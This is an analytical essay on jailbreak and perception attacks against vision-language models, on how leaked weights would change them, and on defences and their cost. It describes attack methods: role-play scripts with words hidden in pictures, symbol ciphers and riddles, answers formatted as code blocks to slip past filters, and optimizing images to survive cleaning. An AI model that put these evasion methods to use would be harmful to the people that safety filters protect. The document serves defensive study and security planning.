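If the full weights of a closed VLM appeared online, optimized images might not be the main danger, because someone who could run the model could also remove its refusals and would then need no image to get harmful help. In November 2026 an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a public version modified in this way. The modified model refused 1 of 100 harmful requests in one test, down from 98, and none of 240 in another, down from 198. It scored no worse on two capability tests, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*.

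People who couldn't afford the hardware for a terabyte-sized model could still use an image jailbreak. Someone with that hardware could optimize an image once and share it, and others could upload it to the official product. If closed models are as vulnerable as the open ones in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, the attack success rate on GPT-5.6 would rise from 42% to between 84% and 98%, unless separate filters caught the requests or answers.

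A leak would help perception attacks more, because they target systems that other people run, and attackers can't achieve that with a private copy of the model. These attacks already succeed about 67% of the time on the newest closed models, so a leak could raise their success rate by at most 33 percentage points. It would also make the changes to an image easier to hide, because attackers who have the target's own encoder can make much smaller changes than public encoders require.

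The attacker would also make a working image much faster than the provider could replace the model. White-box jailbreaks on open models took under 500 steps. If each step took ten seconds on a very large model, 500 steps would take about 83 minutes. Harvey started from a finished model and still needed roughly two months of specialized training to produce its legal model. At that pace, the replacement would take about a thousand times as long as the attack, not counting safety tests and moving customers to the new model.

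The provider could save time by lightly retraining the existing model. In tests on Qwen2-VL, this completely stopped ordinary attack images once the encoder had changed, but images designed to survive retraining still worked most of the time. After a leak, attackers would have good reason to design their images to survive retraining.

Replacing the encoder and connector with newly trained ones should help more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that images optimized on eight close relatives of a model did not transfer to it when its connector had developed differently. The provider could probably keep the expensive language model, but would have to adapt it to the new parts. At best this restores the protection that existed before the leak, since attacks that use public encoders would work about as well as they did then. Attackers could also use the leaked encoder as an additional surrogate.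 Adding the encoder of InternVL3-1B raised one attack's success on a larger relative of that model by 23 points, and a leaked encoder might similarly help attacks on a successor trained in a similar way.

All of this assumes that the provider knows about the leak. The period of exposure is

time exposed = time to discover the theft + time to replace the model.

RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, so a provider could take much longer to discover a theft than to replace the stolen model. Because providers release new models so often, they may well replace the stolen one before they learn of the theft. In 2026 alone, three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, were current enough for researchers to attack. Regular releases therefore limit how long stolen weights remain useful for attacking the provider's current model, but only if the new model doesn't reuse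 the old encoder.

### What the lack of a known case means

Nobody in these incidents is known to have used leaked weights to optimize an image against a closed product. The two confirmed leaks couldn't have led directly to such an attack, because LLaMA and Miqu handled only text. LLaMA did contribute indirectly to research on image attacks. Qi and colleagues optimized some of the first image jailbreaks on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs whose language model, Vicuna, is a fine-tuned LLaMA. But researchers could get LLaMA from Meta with permission, so the leak may have made no difference to that work.

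If someone posted the weights of a leading model on a message board, thousands of people would download them and the press would report the leak within days. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that public leaks of leading models, the kind that would help ordinary jailbreakers, are rare.

The public record is much weaker evidence about secret theft. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If one theft in ten came to light, the chance of hearing about none of five thefts would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A state that stole a model would also have good reasons not to use it for image attacks that might draw attention to the theft.

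A provider that finds a successful attack image with changes of 16/255 can't easily tell whether the attacker used stolen weights or public encoders. Very small changes would be more suspicious. Public attacks on closed models almost always fail at 4/255, so if several images worked with changes below that limit, the provider would have good reason to check whether someone has its encoder. A careful thief could avoid suspicion by making the changes larger than necessary.

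## Tests of defences and how much to spend on robustness to images

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can try an optimized image, a picture with words in it or plain text. If one of the easier attacks already works, withholding the weights changes little. Let s be the success rate of the best attack that needs no gradients. For an attacker who always picks the attack that works best, withholding the weights lowers the success rate by

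value of secrecy = max(s, S_with) − max(s, S_without).

*Jailbreak Connectivity* reports a lowest white-box rate of 84%, used here for S_with, and a result of 42% on GPT-5.6, used here for S_without. With these values, secrecy is worth 42 points if s is below 42%, 19 points if s is 65%, and nothing if s is 84% or more.

### Attacks that need no gradients

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for 35 attacks on 20 models, ten of which accept images. Nine of the attacks use images and the other 26 use only text. None of the 35 used the target's weights. The requests came from HarmBench, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

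The table gives percentages for four of the picture attacks on five of the models. FigStep puts the request in a picture as text. IDEATOR uses a second AI model to create the pictures. MML splits a disguised request between picture and text, and JOOD transforms a picture to make it unfamiliar to the target model.

| Model | FigStep | IDEATOR | MML | JOOD | Average, nine picture attacks | Average, 26 text attacks |
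|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 25.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 75.0 | 38.0 | 19.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.5 | 80.0 | 40.5 | 56.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 35.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

At least one picture attack succeeded 65% of the time or more on each of these models, but it was not the same attack for every model. MML hardly worked on GPT-5.2 but was the most effective picture attack on Claude Haiku 4.5. Text attacks were just as dangerous. EvoSynth, in which several AI agents write and refine attacks, succeeded 74% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least 99% of the time on the nine other models that accept images. If s is that high, withholding the weights gives almost no protection against a user who is willing to run such a system.

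The data show that a model can be easy to jailbreak even when its provider keeps the weights completely secret. They don't support the claim by Wang and colleagues that obscurity gives closed models no protection, because tests of an attack that never uses the weights can't measure the effect of withholding them.

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, compared pictures with text more directly. They designed four picture attacks and built text versions that work in a similar way. One writes the request in invented symbols with a key. Two others replace a dangerous object or a dangerous word in a picture with something harmless and leave the model to infer the original from the context. The last one hides the forbidden idea in riddles. The researchers tried 159 HarmBench requests on six models, and three judge models voted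 on whether each answer gave clear, useful help. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once in five tries, or with at least one combination of riddles:

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, in a picture | 40.9 | 8.2 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Symbols, in text | 10.7 | 5.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
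| Replaced object, in a picture | 4.1 | 11.5 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Replaced word, in a picture | 12.9 | 14.4 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Replaced word, in text | 8.1 | 16.9 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Riddle, in a picture | 13.8 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| Riddle, in text | 39.6 | 24.5 | 67.9 | not given | 51.6 | 62.3 |

Azulay and colleagues argue that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures. Their best evidence is the symbol attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused 95% of the time when the symbols came as text but only 46% when they came as a picture. But attacks don't always work better as pictures. The riddles worked better as text on every model with results for both formats.

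Some of the low attack success rates may not last. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood the task, rather than refusing it, in 37% of its answers to the picture version of the symbol attack. The attack might succeed more often against a model that reads pictures better.

In the experiment, repeated tries also helped the symbol attack a lot on both models, but less than they would have if the tries were independent. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded 15.1% of the time with one try and 40.9% with five, compared with the 56% expected from five independent tries. On GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 3.8% to 8.2%, compared with an expected 18%.

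Rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same attack. Azulay and colleagues also ran FigStep on Claude Haiku 4.5 and got 33.0% with a single try, while Wang and colleagues got 1.5%. Both used HarmBench requests. The studies presumably got different rates because they used different wording around the picture and judged the responses differently, so the values of s above are rough.

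Gray Swan, a company that organizes attacks on AI models, ran a contest from March 19 to April 20, 2025, with $60,000 in prizes for jailbreaking six VLMs with pictures. Contestants could choose their own methods. Croft reports in *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks* that they produced 193,309 conversational turns, 41,233 submissions and 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks, so about 35% of submissions succeeded. The success rate per turn ranged from 5.2% on the most resistant model to 9.4% on the least, but many turns only prepare for a later one.

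The champion reached every goal with small variations on one role-play script, using pictures to hold the words that a text filter would have caught. Other entrants used optical illusions or faint writing. None of the winning methods Croft describes needed a gradient. The goals ranged from instructions for a mail bomb to guessing a stranger's job from a portrait, so the total includes both serious and mild failures.

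### Encoders trained against attacks

Adversarial training is the most direct defence against optimized images. The developer attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the damage:

minimize over θ: E[ max ℓ(θ; x′, y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack like the one a real attacker would run. If it takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one, which is why training a VLM this way from scratch takes so much compute. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* describes fine-tuning an existing encoder as the option that needs less compute. It also describes adversarial training in general as the defence most widely considered effective, partly because it holds up against attackers who adapt.

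*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) further reduces the training needed for the defence. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and uses it to replace the original encoder in models such as LLaVA, so the developer doesn't have to harden the model separately for every task. On ordinary images, the new encoder has to produce vectors close to the original encoder's, because the connector was trained on those.

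The main drawback of adversarial fine-tuning is lower accuracy on images unlike those used in the fine-tuning. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) points out that the usual methods rely on a stand-in classification dataset for correctly labelled images. An encoder can become very good at resisting attacks on that dataset and worse at everything else. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found this effect when using one CLIP model to teach robustness to another. If the teacher had already been adversarially fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, the student did better on that dataset but drastically worse on several others. This loss matters more for a VLM than for a classifier because a VLM has to read receipts, charts and screenshots.

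The same work found that ALIGN, an encoder with a quite different architecture from CLIP's, has some resistance to images made to fool CLIP. Gemma 3 similarly resisted images made on CLIP better than any closed model did. But this resistance comes from differences between the model and the surrogate, so an attacker can remove it by adding ALIGN to the surrogates.

Leaked weights affect adversarial training less than the other defences, because developers normally measure it against an attacker who already has the weights. It was the only one of the five defences that remained effective in Uesato and colleagues' comparison. Its protection depends on the perturbation budget. An encoder trained against changes of 4/255 may fail at 16/255, and someone jailbreaking a chatbot can change an image without limit. Adversarial training therefore suits moderation services and agents better than chat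 assistants.

### Cleaning and detecting images

A provider can alter every image before the model sees it, in the hope of destroying the optimized pattern. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of doing this against IAU-FOA and two earlier perception attacks, MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2. They used 100 pairs of pictures on each of six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are the average success rates in percent:

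| Cleaning method | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 69.0 | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 55.7 | 64.0 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 50.8 | 60.5 | 77.8 |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 49.5 | 56.7 | 73.7 |
| ComDefend, a trained network | 37.0 | 39.3 | 61.8 |
| Median of each 3 by 3 block of pixels | 34.3 | 38.2 | 60.5 |
| DISCO, a trained network | 29.7 | 38.2 | 58.7 |

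The best defence, DISCO, cut the success rate of M-Attack-v2 by about half but that of IAU-FOA by less than a third. IAU-FOA succeeded against DISCO nearly as often as M-Attack-v2 did against no defence, so one generation of better attacks almost cancelled the benefit. Still, a median filter did almost as well as DISCO and takes practically no compute.

Some cleaning methods, such as reducing an image's colour levels, fail because large changes survive them. With 4 bits, each colour value can take 16 levels, about 17 steps apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of 16 steps therefore moves a value to a different level about 94% of the time (16/17), and rounding then makes the change slightly larger. A change of 2 steps would survive only about 12% of the time. Reducing colour levels thus works better against the small changes a white-box attacker can use than against the large ones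 attackers need without the weights.

Cleaning an image also removes real detail. The test used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and asked only for short descriptions, which a little blurring hardly affects. A median filter could make small print unreadable, so a provider whose customers upload invoices would have to measure that loss before using the filter.

IAU-FOA optimizes its images to survive changes in brightness and colour balance, but not these six cleaning methods. An attacker who knows or guesses the method can include it in the optimization:

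minimize E[ L(t(x′)) ], averaged over the transformations t that the provider might apply.

The same approach works against random resizing or cropping. At each step, the attacker averages the gradients from several random versions of the image. With ten versions per step, an image that takes 43 seconds of processor time would take about seven minutes. Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing this way, but they had the classifier's weights. It would be harder for an attacker with only surrogates. But UltraBreak's images already have to survive similar random changes, which helps them transfer. Adding random transformations may therefore mostly stop images that would have failed anyway.

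A provider can also use cleaning to detect attacks, by having the model describe each image before and after cleaning and raising an alarm if the descriptions disagree. Jia and colleagues didn't test this, but their figures give an idea of how it might perform. DISCO lowered IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 58.7%, so at least 31% of the successful images must have stopped producing the chosen description. For M-Attack-v2 the figure is at least 53%. Such a detector would roughly double the cost of processing each image, and an image optimized to survive cleaning would also get past it.

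False alarms are a bigger problem than missed attacks for a service with many honest users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one image in 100,000 is an attack and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. Only about one flagged image in 1,100 would be an attack. A provider couldn't close accounts on that evidence, though it could send flagged images through a slower check.

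### Filters on answers

An output classifier checks the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. It doesn't take the image as input, so it treats a harmful answer the same way whether the answer came from an optimized pattern, a riddle or a role-play script.

Azulay and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, to test this on answers to their symbol attack. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. In the conference's lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, the researchers say it caught "the vast majority" and urge AI companies to put such a classifier on every model. A classifier of this size adds about 2% to the computation per word when run alongside a 32-billion-parameter model.

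Refusals are an easy test for false alarms, because they contain nothing harmful. A harder test would use legitimate answers about medicines, explosives in mining or the history of terrorism. How many legitimate answers the defence would block is therefore still uncertain. Its benefit could also shrink once attackers adapt. Croft reports that in the Gray Swan contest, answers formatted as code blocks got past automated checks more often than ordinary paragraphs. An attacker might ask for an answer in a code block or a cipher.

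Filtering a model's answers reduces how much protection withholding the weights adds. If a filter stops 90% of harmful answers, an attack that succeeds 42% of the time without the weights would succeed about 4% of the time, and one that succeeds 84% of the time with the weights would succeed about 8% of the time. The gap shrinks from 42 percentage points to about 4. This assumes that the filter catches harmful answers from both attacks equally often, and that its own weights stay secret or don't help the attacker.

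Output filters do not stop most perception attacks, because a false description of a photograph is ordinary, harmless text. Only someone who can see the photograph would know that the description is wrong.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An agent that reads a stranger's picture can do damage without writing anything a filter would flag as harmful. The provider can instead restrict the agent's actions, for example by blocking payments or asking the user to approve them.

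Anthropic tested such limits for Claude Opus 5 and reported the results in its system card, the safety document it published with the model. The tests covered prompt injection through web pages, files and screenshots. One safeguard is a set of probes that inspect incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the models reasoning before they acted:

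| Model | Computer use: no safeguards | Computer use: probes | Browser: no safeguards | Browser: probes and blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 5.11 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0 |

In the computer-use test, probes alone stopped 28% to 54% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the browser test, probes and blocked actions together stopped practically all such attacks, even for models that did badly without these defences. The two tests used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of blocking actions. The results still suggest that a weak model with good limits can be safer than a strong model without any.

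The zeros are also somewhat uncertain. The browser test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, no successes in 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't give the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocked, which is the main drawback for users. Limits also can't stop an agent from taking a permitted action for a false reason. For example, an agent that misreads a product photograph can buy the wrong item without exceeding its spending limit.

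### What the system cards cover

The prompt-injection section of the Claude Opus 5 card reports no test with optimized images. The attackers planted instructions, and the successful attacks made the model follow them. The test didn't measure whether the model could recognize what a picture showed.

Resistance to planted instructions doesn't seem to carry over to perception. On a benchmark of 1,130 planted instructions, which Anthropic built with Gray Swan and government institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Jia and colleagues' perception attack, which tries to make a model describe the wrong picture, succeeded 75.6% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who chose between the two by prompt-injection score would have picked the model more vulnerable to the perception attack.

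OpenAI claims in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. The claim covers jailbreaks in general, without separating images from text, so customers can't tell from it whether the 42% success rate of optimized images on GPT-5.6 has fallen.

A more useful disclosure would give the success rates of white-box and surrogate attacks on the same model with the same requests, with filters on and off. These four percentages would reveal very little to an attacker.

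### Whether to assume that attackers have the weights

One side of a long dispute holds that defenders should spend their money on stopping the simpler attacks that people actually use. The title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, sums up this view. The Gray Swan contest is good evidence for it. People competing for $60,000 over a month were free to optimize images on open models, but the winning methods Croft described were role-play, hidden words and visual tricks. The OpenRT results also support this view, since text attacks alone broke nearly every model.

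However, people choose the easiest attack that works, so the contest mostly shows which attacks were easiest in 2025. If providers fix the simple attacks, some attackers will move on to others. Gradients have also become easy to use, because the code for both UltraBreak and IAU-FOA is public and people can run it without knowing what gradients are. The contest was also about jailbreaks, and a role-play script doesn't help someone who wants a content filter to misread a photograph without visibly changing it.

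Others argue that defenders should assume the attacker has the weights. Their best evidence is that weaker assumptions have often failed, as when Athalye, Nasr and their colleagues broke defences and when the weights of LLaMA and Miqu leaked. Withholding weights can also become less protective as surrogate attacks improve, even if the weights never leak.

Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning. Its testers optimized their attacks against the test scenarios and had many attempts at each one. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have neither advantage, since they don't know the details of the target system and repeated attempts may expose them.

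One objection is that preparing for the worst case everywhere wastes money. A hardened encoder may read ordinary images less well in order to stop an attack that might never come, and a chat assistant that uses one would still be vulnerable to attacks through text.

The two positions conflict less if testing and spending are separate decisions. Developers should test as if the attacker has the weights, because developers already have them, the test takes few resources, and a weaker test can be badly misleading. How much to spend on fixing what the test finds should depend on how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do.

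### A spending comparison with invented numbers

Suppose three services process images for a year. All the numbers here are invented, although some of the success rates are close to measured ones.

| Service | Images a year | Share that are optimized attacks | Success without the weights | Success with the weights | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 42% | 90% | $1,000 |
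| Agent reading strangers' images | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 20% | $10,000 |
| Image-moderation service | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 65% | 95% | $10 |

Attacks on the agent have low success rates because the false reading also has to lead to a harmful action. For the chat assistant, only the success that the optimized image adds beyond an easy text attack counts. If the text attack would have worked 40% of the time anyway, the image adds only 2 percentage points without the weights and 50 with them.

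If q is the chance that attackers have the weights that year, the expected loss is

loss = number of attacks × [ (1 − q) · S_without + q · S_with ] × harm per success,

with the added points in place of the full rates for the chat assistant. Without a leak, for example, the agent's provider expects 1,000 attacks, 50 successes and a loss of $500,000.

| Chance of a leak | Chat assistant | Agent | Moderation service |
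|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| 1% | $24,800 | $515,000 | $653,000 |
| 10% | $68,000 | $650,000 | $680,000 |
| 50% | $260,000 | $1,250,000 | $800,000 |

A leak matters most, in proportion, to the chat assistant, whose expected loss grows thirteenfold from the first row to the last. It hardly matters to the moderation service, which can't rely on secrecy anyway because attackers without the weights already succeed most of the time.

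If a hardened encoder cost $300,000 a year, including the customers lost to lower accuracy, and halved every success rate, it would save the moderation service $325,000 and so pay for itself even with no risk of a leak. For it to pay for itself at the other two providers, the risk of a leak would have to be at least 7% for the agent's provider and about 65% for the chat assistant's, which is hard to believe for a company with decent security.

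The order in which a provider buys defences matters too. Suppose the agent's provider can first pay $300,000 for action limits that stop 90% of the harm. The limits would save $450,000 even without a leak. The hardened encoder would then save at most $100,000 a year, even if a leak were certain, so it would no longer be worth buying.

The chat assistant's provider should consider defences that aren't specific to images. If its users also make 100,000 easy text attacks a year, with the same 40% success rate and $1,000 of harm per success, those attacks cost $40 million a year. An output filter that stops 90% of them saves $36 million and also reduces the damage from optimized images.

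If each successful attack on the agent cost $100,000 instead of $10,000, the encoder would again be worth buying at a leak risk of 7% or more, even with the action limits in place. The formula treats attacks as separate events, but one altered picture on a popular website could reach thousands of agents in a day. A provider might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that.
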